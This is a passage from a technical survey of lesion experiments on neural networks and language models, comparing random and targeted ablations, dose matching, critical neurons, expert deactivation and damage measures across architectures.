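Redundancy may depend even on the random seed. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) describes ten transformers that learned to sort, each trained from a different seed. Lesioning a group of components together lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points in one model and 73 in another, while individual lesions lowered it by about 3 points on average. Accuracy can exaggerate such differences, but a spread this wide suggests that one model of each size is too few to establish a trend in redundancy.

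## Random and targeted lesions: is the computation spread out or concentrated?

When Gong and colleagues lesioned three particular heads together in GPT-2 small, the known backup heads contributed much more. A random lesion would rarely hit all three, so comparing lesions of important units with random lesions of the same size can test how evenly a model spreads its computation.

The experimenter ranks the units by some measure of importance, removes them from the top down, and plots performance against the number removed. The experimenter then plots a second curve for units removed in random order, averaged over many orders. The two curves nearly coincide if all units contribute about equally, but the targeted curve falls much earlier if performance depends mostly on a few units. A wide gap is stronger evidence that the computation is concentrated than a narrow gap is that it is spread out,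 because a poor ranking also gives a narrow gap.

### Measuring the gap

With f for the fraction of units removed, the gap between the curves is:

gap(f) = harm from targeted lesion(f) − harm from random lesion(f)

Roll and colleagues found that Gemma-3-1B's responses after a lesion targeted at the attention key weights were about a tenth as long as its responses after random lesions of equal sparsity.

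Removing the same fraction of units in random and targeted lesions does not match the dose if some units have much larger outputs than others. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units with orthogonal outputs, ten of length 10 and 990 of length 1. The total activation energy, the sum of the squared lengths, is 1,990. Removing the ten large units removes 1% of the units but about 50% of the energy, while removing ten random units removes 1% of the energy on average. The curves for random and targeted lesions would separate even if later layers responded only to the amount of energy lost.

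The experimenter should therefore also compare random and targeted lesions that remove equal energy. In this example, a random lesion has to remove about 500 units to take out as much energy as removing the ten large ones. If both lesions then do the same harm, the difference in output size explains the gap. If removing the ten still does more harm, they matter for some other reason.

Matching by energy alone can hide concentration, though, so a comparison by number of units is also necessary. If each unit carries its own piece of information, the random lesion destroys about 500 pieces and the targeted one destroys ten. Equal harm would then mean that each of the ten matters about 50 times as much as a typical unit.

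In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing ordinary activations cannot remove as much energy as zeroing the most extreme ones. Sun and colleagues broke this model by zeroing its four massive activations, but a control lesion that zeroed four activations close to the median in size did no harm. The four massive activations they list have a combined energy of about 10 million, while four activations at the median magnitude of 0.2 have 0.16, so the control lesion was about 60 million times weaker. Even zeroing all of the roughly 40,000 other activations would remove less than 4% as much energy as zeroing the massive ones. An experimenter could match the doses only by shrinking the massive activations slightly instead of zeroing them.

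### Single units in image networks

The debate over single units goes back to *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018). They trained image classifiers on data with some of the labels shuffled, so the networks could fit those labels only by memorizing them. Every network started with near 100% accuracy on its training images. They then zeroed larger and larger random sets of units and measured that accuracy again. Networks that had memorized more labels generally lost accuracy sooner. The same happened with noise scaled to each unit's variance, a control that the similar experiment by Ren and colleagues lacked.

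Networks of equal size can also differ in their robustness to lesions without any shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same design on the same correctly labelled images. The five that did best on new images withstood random lesions better than the five that did worst.

Robustness at a small dose did not always extend to a larger one. Networks trained on shuffled labels with 10 to 30% dropout tolerated random removal up to about the dropout fraction used in training, then lost accuracy quickly. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a network needs only enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout applied in training.

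They also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class of image are especially important. With μ_max for a unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ_rest for its average on all the others, they defined:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was 0.10 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.43 in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading.

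Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that average accuracy hides the harm done by removing a unit. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed one unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With so many classes, a 23-point fall in one lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

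They then removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of units at random had a negligible effect. If they used the same images to choose the units and to measure the drop in accuracy, the gap between targeted and random removal is somewhat overstated, but chance is unlikely to explain most of it.

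Zhou and colleagues point out that the two studies are compatible. A unit can matter little for the average image but be important for a few classes, and selectivity did predict the largest harm to any single class. The gap between random and targeted lesions therefore depends on the response measure as well as the dose.

### Removing a few units, or keeping only those

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) traced massive activations to a few units in a single early feed-forward block. Each unit computes its value from two rows of weights, so zeroing both rows silences it. In the removal test, they silenced the five units with the largest values at the start-of-text marker. In Llama-3-8B, the rows for these units contain about 0.0005% of the model's weights. In the keep test, they silenced every unit in the block except those five.

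The removal test shows whether the block needs the selected units, and the keep test shows whether it can work without the rest. Using both tests distinguishes cases that would look the same with only one of them.

| Role of the selected units | Removing them | Keeping only them |
|---|---|---|
| They do all the block's necessary work | Harmful | Harmless |
| They do part of it, and other units do the rest | Harmful | Harmful |
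| Other units can replace them | Harmless | Harmless |
| They do nothing useful, but other units do | Harmless | Harmful |

The next table gives the results for three Llama models. Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 40%.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Five units removed | Only five units kept | Rise in log perplexity, removed | Rise in log perplexity, kept |
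|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% | 2.90 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% | 7.14 | 0.56 |

Removing five units reduced all three models to guessing, so a fiftyfold increase in size gave no protection. In the keep test, however, one unit was enough to almost restore the original accuracy in Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, while the models with 70 billion or more needed about 30. The larger models' wider blocks explain little of this difference, because one unit is 0.007% of the block in Llama-3-8B and 30 units are 0.1% of the block in Llama-3-70B.

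This block's computation therefore seems less concentrated in the larger models, although the trend is not smooth. With only five units kept, the 405B model lost far less accuracy than the 70B model. The ranking also depends on the measure, since in the keep test the 70B model had the smallest rise in log perplexity but the largest fall in accuracy.

The keep test leaves intact both the attention block in the same layer and every other layer. It shows that most units in one feed-forward block are dispensable while the rest of the model works normally, but it does not show that five units can run a language model on their own.

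Other families behave differently. In Gemma-2 models, silencing the whole block did no noticeable harm, perhaps because these models also normalize each block's output. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) was fragile, but Phi-3-medium (14 billion) was not. Oh and colleagues suggest that dropout combined with longer training protected the larger model. Phi-3-medium did train on more tokens in total, but on fewer per parameter (about 340, compared with 870), so comparing these two models can't isolate an effect of size.

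### Critical neurons in 21 language models

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, counted how many neurons a targeted lesion needs to disable a model. They added noise to the model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons in that order until perplexity on a short passage had risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. The table shows two of the five model families.

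| Model | Neurons zeroed | Per 100 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 0.26 |

Across all 21 models, there is no clear trend between model size and the number of neurons that must be lesioned to disrupt a model (rank correlation about −0.1). In the Llama family, disrupting the largest model took the most neurons but the smallest fraction of them. Compared with the 1B model, it looks slightly more robust by number and about ten times as fragile by fraction.

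Raising the perplexity threshold would make the difference between Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-7B much larger. In Qwen2.5-32B, lesioning 45 neurons was enough to raise perplexity tenfold, but lesioning 1,000 was not enough to raise it a hundredfold. In Gemma-7B, lesioning a single set of three neurons was enough to meet every threshold that Qin and colleagues tried.

Even the fractions depend on what counts as a neuron. The rate Qin and colleagues give for Llama-3-8B implies about 226 million neurons. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.2 million in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

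Random masking did far less harm than zeroing the few critical neurons. In three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually. Zeroing up to 1,000 of the most active neurons did more harm, but still much less than zeroing the critical ones. This is the closest Qin and colleagues come to an energy control, and it suggests that activation size alone doesn't explain the gap. The comparison is imperfect because a list of very active neurons could contain most of a critical set and still miss one of its members.

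The effects of random lesions varied widely in smaller models. Over 100 trials in Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing 1,000 random neurons in one type of feed-forward matrix raised perplexity from 18 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191. This spread implies that a few lesions raised perplexity far more than the rest, so the median would describe a typical lesion better than the average does. These trials also drew neurons from matrices other than those containing most of the critical neurons, so they do not separate the effect of selecting important neurons from that of selecting a vulnerable type of matrix.

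### Why random lesions miss small critical sets

Qin and colleagues also lesioned every subset of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Zeroing any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to between 22.7 and 24.9. Zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Log perplexity rose by 11.4 when all four were zeroed together, while the increases from zeroing each one alone add up to 0.09.

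Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining neurons partly compensate when others are removed. This fits the results better than their description of the neurons as a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. If each neuron needed the other three, losing one would break the model. Any one of the four can apparently perform most of the function, so a function can be redundant and still be concentrated in a tiny part of a model.

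Random lesions rarely find such a set. If a function survives as long as one of k units remains, a lesion that removes each unit with probability f destroys the function with probability:

P = f^k

With k = 4, removing 10% of all units at random destroys the function in 0.01% of trials, and removing half of them destroys it in about 6%. If nothing else limited performance, the random curve would reach its halfway point only at a dose of 84%. A targeted lesion of the four relevant units would destroy the function every time, so robustness to random damage does not show that every part of a model is dispensable.

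This formula does not include the total number of units, N, so two models of different sizes with the same k would have the same random curve if this function were all that mattered. The targeted lesion, however, removes a fraction k/N of the units, which is smaller in the larger model. Matching by fraction would then make the larger model look more fragile to targeted lesions, even though both have the same number of backups.

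### What the critical units do

Losing a unit can disable a model even if the unit doesn't carry the ability being tested. Massive activations are the clearest example, because the model needs only their average values. Sun and colleagues found that in the layers after these activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them, so zeroing the activations probably disrupts attention throughout the model. The units in the keep test may likewise preserve a constant that later layers need, rather than knowledge of language.

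The critical neurons may also help set the scale of activations. When Qin and colleagues zeroed these neurons in Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity rose from 5.5 to 3.9 million, but when they reversed the neurons' sign, it rose only to 26. Reversing the sign changes an output by twice its length, so the perturbation has four times the energy of zeroing, but it preserves the output's magnitude. If the neurons mainly carried information in their sign, reversal should have been more harmful than zeroing. With the neurons at half strength, perplexity was 6.1.

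Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. This consistency rules out rounding errors, but not unusually large activations. They also report that the average change in normalization values was exactly zero, which is hard to believe if they measured activations before and after such a damaging lesion.

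Some lesioned models scored below chance, which suggests that they failed to produce answers at all. Qin and colleagues accepted answers to one multiple-choice test only in a fixed wording, and three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters scored zero after the lesion. Choosing options at random would have got some questions right. Oh and colleagues' models also failed after targeted lesions, but they scored close to 40%, as guessing would.

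Ji and colleagues report a similar split between accuracy and perplexity. They zeroed neurons that were highly active on four different kinds of prompt. Qwen3-8B scored zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, but its perplexity on C4 rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Zeroing an equal number of random neurons raised it to 17.2. In Qwen3-0.6B, the targeted lesion also reduced every score to zero, but perplexity rose from 30 to 340. The larger model therefore looks much more robust on perplexity but no more robust on accuracy.

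These neurons do not seem to be simple constants. In Llama-3.1-8B, fixing them at their average values reduced every test score to zero, just as zeroing them did. But Ji and colleagues fixed them throughout the generated response, while Sun and colleagues replaced massive activations only where they occurred, in a single layer. The lesions differ too much to show that only one set of units carries information. Ji and colleagues' other controls included larger random sets, neurons with large weights, and random neurons from the same types of matrix. None of these caused a collapse, but none was matched for the amount of activation energy removed.

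Training can reduce a model's dependence on a few units without reducing its ability. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for 579 steps while randomly zeroing the weights behind its massive activations, less and less often as training went on. The intact model scored 76.4%, compared with 76.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they removed three of the critical units, its score fell only to 72.7%, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model's score fell to 40.3%. The protection was much weaker with another fine-tuning method, where the score after removal was 47.7% with random zeroing and 40.4% without it.

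## Comparing different architectures

The same lesion can deliver different doses to two models with the same width, depth and training length, because its effect depends on what surrounds the damaged part. Architectures differ in where they normalize, which blocks feed into which, and how many of their weights they use for each token.

### Connections between blocks

Deleting a layer changes a network more if it has no residual connections. In a plain network like this, each layer's output replaces its input, so deleting layer 5 gives layer 6 the output of layer 4, a kind of input it never received in training. In a residual network, layer 6 still receives the usual sum with one term missing. The plain network's performance should therefore drop more, even if neither network has backup components that compensate for the deleted layer. Some image networks also have layers that change the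 number of channels. An experimenter can't delete these layers because the next layer would receive an input of the wrong size.

The position of the normalization layers also changes the dose. Llama models normalize only each block's input, OLMo 2 models normalize the output, and Gemma 3 models normalize both. Suppose a block's output has length 1, and an experimenter zeroes a random fraction s of the weights in the block's last matrix. If the terms in each output sum have random signs, the new output has length √(1 − s), and its cosine with the original is also √(1 − s). Without output normalization, the error added to the residual stream has length √s. Output normalization rescales the damaged output to length 1, and the error becomes √(2 − 2√(1 − s)).

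| Weights zeroed | Error without output normalization | Error with output normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.34 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With output normalization, zeroing 99% of the matrix disturbs the residual stream more than zeroing all of it, because the remaining 1% produces an almost random vector that normalization scales to full strength. A dose-response curve could therefore fall as the dose reaches 100% in a design with output normalization but not in one without it.

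Designs also differ in whether a layer's two blocks run in sequence or in parallel. In GPT-2 the feed-forward block reads the stream after attention has added its output. In Pythia both blocks read the same input:

x_next = x + Attention(Norm(x)) + FeedForward(Norm(x))

Zeroing the attention output in layer 5 changes the input to layer 5's feed-forward block in GPT-2, which runs the two blocks in sequence. In Pythia, the first feed-forward block affected is in layer 6. The damage therefore reaches a feed-forward block one layer earlier in GPT-2, and that block may repair some of it. Deleting the whole layer avoids this difference, so the layer deletions that Lad and colleagues ran on both families are easier to compare than attention lesions would be.

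### Dropout, gates and shared keys

Randomly zeroing 10% of activations and scaling up the rest reproduces an ordinary training step for a model trained with 10% dropout, but it is a new kind of input for a model trained without dropout. Dropout protected the networks that Morcos and colleagues lesioned only up to about the training rate, so a comparison between models with and without dropout needs doses well above that rate. It should also use the same scaling in both models, since omitting the scaling adds a 10% loss of signal that did not occur in either model's training.

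Feed-forward blocks come in two main kinds. In the older kind, each unit applies a simple function to one weighted sum of the inputs. In the gated kind, each unit multiplies two such sums, one from a "gate" matrix and one from an "up" matrix, and a "down" matrix then adds the results to the residual stream. Zeroing a random half of the input weights halves each sum on average. An active unit in the older kind therefore falls to about half its original value, while one in the gated kind falls to about a quarter because both factors halve.

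Zeroing an entire matrix can have the same effect as zeroing a different one. In a gated block without bias terms, zeroing the gate, up or down matrix removes the block's output. In attention, the query and key matrices determine how much each token attends to the others, so zeroing either one spreads attention evenly over the available tokens. The value and output matrices determine what each token takes from the others, so zeroing either one removes the attention output. Zeroing each of these seven matrices in turn therefore produces only three distinct lesions.

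The relative sizes of the matrices also vary between models. If the key matrix has d² weights and the gate matrix has 4d², the gate matrix is four times as large. Many recent models share one set of keys among several query heads, and sharing among four heads raises the ratio to 16. Zeroing the keys in one layer is then a much smaller lesion relative to a feed-forward lesion in the same layer.

### Switching off experts

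A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. For every token, a router gives each expert a probability, picks the k highest, and adds up their outputs y with weights g:

output = g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ + … + g_k y_k

OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses 8 of them per token, so it activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters. Switching off half the experts removes about half of the expert weights. But if the router picks replacements, each token still uses 8 experts, and the number of active weights doesn't fall. In a dense model, where every token uses every weight, 50% sparsity halves both the total and the active weights.

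The experimenter also has to decide how to set the weights g of the surviving experts. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares four options on identical sets of disabled experts, which are the half with the lowest activation in each layer. "Reroute" picks replacements for the disabled experts and computes their weights as in training. "Freeze" keeps the router's original choices and weights and drops the disabled experts' contributions. "Rescale" does the same but scales the surviving weights to sum to 1. "Reroute, raw" picks replacements and uses the router's original probabilities as weights.

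The next table converts their WikiText-2 perplexities into rises in log perplexity.

| Model | Weights in training | Reroute | Freeze | Rescale | Reroute, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sum to 1 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 2.64 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Raw probabilities | 1.61 | 0.65 | 10.27 | 0.61 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | Sum to 1 | 1.72 | 2.66 | 2.24 | 7.17 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | Sum to 1 | 2.07 | 3.32 | 3.01 | 6.10 |
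| OLMoE-1B-7B | Raw probabilities | 3.06 | 4.30 | 7.30 | 3.48 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a perplexity of 17 when frozen and about 259,000 when rescaled, although the same experts survive in both cases. The difference comes from the scale of the experts' combined weight. If the chosen experts' raw probabilities sum to 0.4 in training and the survivors' sum to 0.2, rescaling multiplies every surviving contribution by 5, so the combined weight is 2.5 times what later layers were trained on. In a model whose expert weights always sum to 1, rescaling restores the usual total, and using raw probabilities is the harmful option because it shrinks that total. Cheng and colleagues predicted the worst option for each of five models from its training rule alone, and all five predictions were correct.

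Rescaling makes DeepSeek-V2-Lite look the most fragile of the five models, while rerouting with raw probabilities makes it look the most robust. Rerouting with raw probabilities also reverses the order of the two Granite models, so the larger one looks more fragile. By contrast, "reroute" and "freeze" suit both training rules and rank the five models in the same order. Five models can't establish a general rule, but the agreement between the two methods is a good reason to use only lesions that leave the weighting as it was in training.

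Some experts also matter far more than others. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced massive activations to a few experts in early layers, much as Oh and colleagues traced them to a few units in dense models. Removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing random experts left it at 8.71. In DeepSeek-R1, removing 10 of 15,677 experts raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18 but lowered the average score on five difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming from 75.6 to 1.8.

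Mixtral 8x7B has a single such expert among its 256. A random lesion of 10% of the experts would include it in about one trial out of ten, so an average over all trials would not represent either the trials that include it or those that don't. Removing one expert is also a different dose in each model because experts vary in size. Dividing each model's parameters by its number of experts gives roughly 180 million per expert in Mixtral and 5 million in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

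### An expert against a neuron

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to put a dense model, OLMo, and an expert-routed model, OLMoE, on a common scale in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They describe the two models as sharing a tokenizer, depth and training corpus. They fine-tuned each model on speech from people with Broca's aphasia (halting, simplified speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little meaning), ranked units by their contribution to that training, and damaged up to the top 2% in the original models. A unit was one feed-forward dimension in OLMo and one whole expert in OLMoE.

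In both OLMo and OLMoE, targeted lesions lowered scores on a clinical language test more than random lesions did. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion did more harm than the Broca lesion. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixture-of-experts architecture keeps language functions more separate.

The doses make that conclusion uncertain. Two percent of OLMoE's 1,024 experts is about 20. Each token passes through 128 experts (8 in each of 16 layers), so it could lose none of them or as many as 16%, depending on how many damaged experts the router picks. Every token in OLMo loses the same 2% of dimensions. Unequal use of the two sets of experts could therefore produce the gap in OLMoE without any difference in function. The experimenters could check this by counting how often the router chose each set.

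The main lesion also replaced weights with random values instead of zeros, and the spread of those values depends on the matrix's dimensions. The standard deviation would be 0.026 for a matrix between 2,048 coordinates and 1,024 units, and 0.014 for one between 2,048 coordinates and 8,192 units. The same formula can therefore add more noise per weight to a small expert than to a large dense block.

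### Recurrent state-space layers

A state-space layer replaces attention with a running state that it updates at every token. In the simplest case, with a decay a between 0 and 1:

state_t = a × state_{t−1} + b × input_t

Noise added to the state at one token is still there at the next, reduced by the factor a. If the experimenter adds fresh noise at every token, with a standard deviation of ρ times the state's RMS, the total after n tokens is:

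total relative noise = ρ √( (1 − a^(2n)) / (1 − a²) )

In a long text, the noise accumulated in a state-space layer's state approaches 2.3ρ for a decay of 0.9 and 7.1ρ for a decay of 0.99. An attention layer has no such state. Noise in its output at one token enters that token's stream and reaches other tokens only through attention in later layers. The same noise per token is therefore a larger dose for a state-space layer with a long memory, and that dose grows with the length of the text. Dividing ρ by the square-root factor corrects for this in the simple case.

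Zeroing is also ambiguous, because it can apply to the decay or to the stored weight that determines it. Setting the decay a to zero makes the layer discard all information from before the current token. In Mamba, a widely used state-space design, the decay is exp(−Δ·exp(A)), where A is the stored weight and Δ is a positive, input-dependent step size. Pruning A to zero makes the decay exp(−Δ), which is an ordinary value. This changes how long the layer retains information but deletes nothing, so counting it towards the model's sparsity would overstate the dose.

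### Aphasia symptoms in three model families

In one of the broadest lesion comparisons across dense architectures, Roll and colleagues tested five models of about 1 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3. The Gemma model has 26 layers and the others have 16. The researchers zeroed a random 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one of the seven attention and feed-forward matrices, in one layer at a time. The damaged models then answered 20 short prompts, such as a request to repeat a word or describe a scene. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each of the 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms.

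Attention and feed-forward lesions caused similar amounts of damage. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention lesions and 59.4% after feed-forward lesions. Vague, formulaic and off-topic answers were more common after feed-forward lesions. The distance between the two lists of average symptom rates was 3.7 percentage points over all severities and 8.1 at full severity. Lesions beyond about 70% of the network's depth had almost no effect.

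The three families had very similar symptom profiles. The average cosine between families was 0.936 for attention lesions and 0.944 for feed-forward lesions. But these raw profiles include symptoms that the intact models already had. On prompts that asked for connected text, repetitive, formulaic and off-topic symptoms had an average rate of 32.3% in intact models and 33.4% in lesioned ones. A shared baseline this large pushes the cosine towards 1. For example, if two intact models have symptom rates of 30% and 5%, and a lesion adds 3 percentage points to the first symptom in one model and to the second symptom in the other, the raw profiles have a cosine of 0.99 even though the lesions increased different symptoms.

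Subtracting the attention profile from the feed-forward profile gives a better test because it cancels the baseline. Across the three families, each family's difference had a cosine of 0.69 to 0.95 with the pooled difference. The families seem to agree, but less closely than 0.94 suggests, and each is compared with a pool that includes it. With only three families, the agreement is not statistically significant at the family level.

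Roll and colleagues also found that the query and key lesions resembled each other, as did the value and output lesions. At full severity the lesions in each pair are identical, so the resemblance is informative only at partial severities. Their results for Gemma, with the first 13 layers damaged at once, are consistent with this. Zeroing the whole gate matrix gave the same scores on every measure as zeroing the whole up matrix, but at 75% severity the up lesion left answers almost twice as long as the gate lesion did.

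Within each comparison, the researchers matched the model, the layer and the percentage of weights zeroed, but not the number of weights. In the same 13 Gemma layers, fully lesioning the key weights zeroes 3.8 million weights, while fully lesioning the gate weights zeroes 103.5 million. At the same percentage, feed-forward lesions also changed the residual stream about twice as much as key lesions in Gemma 3 1B, and about ten times as much in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

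In two of the models, feed-forward lesions were paired with attention lesions that changed the next-token probabilities and the final stream by similar amounts. The profiles in a pair still differed by a median of 27 percentage points. Single lesions scored on 20 prompts are noisy, so that figure needs a baseline. In a separate check on Gemma, key and feed-forward lesions differed by 17 points, but repeating the same lesion with a new random mask gave a difference of 13.5 points. A control that replaced weights with their mean instead of zero adds little evidence, because the means were only 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced.

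Instruction tuning reduced the symptoms by 81%, but the base and tuned versions of a model had similar symptom profiles (average correlation 0.86). Two models with the same architecture and size can therefore differ fivefold in total symptoms. Part of that gap may have existed before any lesion, because intact base models often ramble or repeat themselves.

The 7-billion-parameter model that showed no symptoms after damage to one layer came from a different family, Qwen 2.5. When the researchers damaged several of its layers at once, the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions returned. Zeroing 25% of the gate weights produced repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for the same lesion to the keys. One layer is 3.6% of this model's 28 layers and 3.8% of Gemma's 26, so the fraction of layers damaged can't explain why Gemma had symptoms and the 7B model did not. Differences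 in family, width and training could still explain the difference, and the 7B test covered only 12 lesion conditions. In the 3B model, damage to the gate in an early layer lowered accuracy on grammar questions by 52.5 points, but the researchers ran that check on the 7B model only in the middle of the network.

### Language units in many models

Researchers can also match lesions across architectures by applying the same selection procedure to every model. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did this in *The LLM Language Network*, using a procedure borrowed from brain imaging. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and looked for the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, so Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. In ten models, they zeroed the most selective 0.125% to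 1% of units and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random units.

Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered the average score on three language benchmarks by between 13 points (GPT-2 XL) and 39 points (LLaMA-2-13B). Zeroing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.5 to 2.9 points in nine of the models. In Gemma-2B the drop was 9.5 points, averaged over three random sets, and one set could account for most of it. The controls matched the number of units but not their activation energy, so larger activations in the top units could explain part of the gap between the top-unit and random lesions.

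The two LLaMA-2 models in the study change places as the dose rises.

| Language units zeroed | Points lost, LLaMA-2-7B | Points lost, LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 20.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.25% | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| 0.5% | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| 1% | 32.0 | 38.9 |

The larger model's score drops less than a third as much as the smaller model's at the smallest dose, but drops more at the two largest. The larger model starts three points higher, so it has slightly more to lose, but its final scores at those two doses are also lower. Testing only the smallest dose would have made the larger model look much more robust, while testing only the largest would have made it look less robust.

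When AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units for hard arithmetic or for reasoning about other people's beliefs, lesioning those units had the expected effect in some models but not in others. This inconsistency need not mean that the models are organized differently. Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 24.8% on the four-choice mathematics test before any lesion, no better than guessing, so lesions could not have shown whether it had units specialized for mathematics.

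The grammar lesions by Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a narrower version of this procedure. For each of 67 patterns, they selected the top 1% of units using half of the sentence pairs and tested the lesion on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for lesions of random units. Across the seven models, the average drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B. Mistral-7B lost 12.7 points, although it has the same width as the DeepSeek model (4,096) and only two more layers (32 instead of 30). Parameter count, depth and width evidently don't explain most of this variation.

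A clearer pattern is that tests of the same kind of agreement share more units with each other than with tests from other categories. On average across the seven models, two tests of determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books") had 69% of their selected units in common, while a determiner-noun test shared only 10% with tests from other categories. For subject-verb agreement, the figures were 40% and 9%. These overlaps were measured in intact models, so they don't depend on a lesion dose.

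### Comparing patterns and comparing amounts

The pattern of damage across tasks or symptoms is easier to compare between architectures than the total damage. If an unnoticed design difference triples the effective dose in one model, all its losses grow by roughly the same factor as long as they are small. Dividing each loss by the total removes that factor. In the aphasia study, the base and tuned models had similar patterns of damage but very different totals.

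This works only when the models are damaged to a similar degree. Suppose a light lesion lowers a model's score by 20 points on one task and 5 on another, and a heavy lesion reduces both to chance, a drop of 40 points each. The first drop was four times the second and now equals it, though the model's organization hasn't changed. The experimenter should therefore raise the dose in each model until the overall damage is similar, subtract each intact model's profile, and compare the results. Even then, the pattern can depend on how the answers are scored. When Roll and colleagues rescored a sample of answers with a different language model, attention and feed-forward lesions still differed, but the direction of the difference had a cosine of −0.38 with the original direction.

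Total damage can be compared in fewer cases, where the models share a design or differ in one known feature and the lesion is compatible with how each was trained. The two Granite models come close to meeting these conditions under rerouting and freezing, and the larger one lost less under both. The two models in the *Mix-LN* study differed only in where they applied normalization, so their total damage can be used to compare those designs. For models from different developers, a difference in total damage combines the effects of architecture, training data, training length and activation statistics, and even the 17-fold gap between Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B can't be attributed to any one of them.

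## Measuring the response and designing a comparison

The choice of damage measure can change which of two models looks more robust, even when they receive equivalent doses. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) reports perplexity for several models pruned with SparseGPT. At 80% sparsity, perplexity rose from 11.5 to 45.3 in OPT-13B and from 5.9 to 36.1 in LLaMA-33B. OPT-13B had the larger increase in perplexity (33.8 points against 30.2) but the smaller increase in log perplexity (1.37 against 1.81). The same rise in log perplexity adds more perplexity points to a model that starts with a higher perplexity.

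### Four measures on one invented pair

Suppose a small and a large model take a four-choice test before and after the same lesion. Guessing scores 25%. The experimenter also measures loss and KL divergence on ordinary text. The values in this table are invented.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Which looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 45%, 35% | 85%, 70% | |
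| Accuracy lost | 10 points | 15 points | Small |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 50% | 25% | Large |
| Rise in loss | 0.20 | 0.30 | Small |
| KL divergence | 0.35 | 0.30 | Large |

The small model can lose only 20 points before it reaches chance, while the large one can lose 60, so comparing points lost favours the small model. Dividing the points lost by each model's above-chance accuracy before the lesion corrects for this, but the result is less precise for the weaker model. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each lesioned score is about 1.5 points, which is 7.5% of the small model's range and 2.4% of the large one's. The result would be almost meaningless for a model that starts at 27%.

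Ceiling effects can also hide damage. If both models score 99% on an easy test, a lesion can considerably weaken their preference for the right answers without changing either score.

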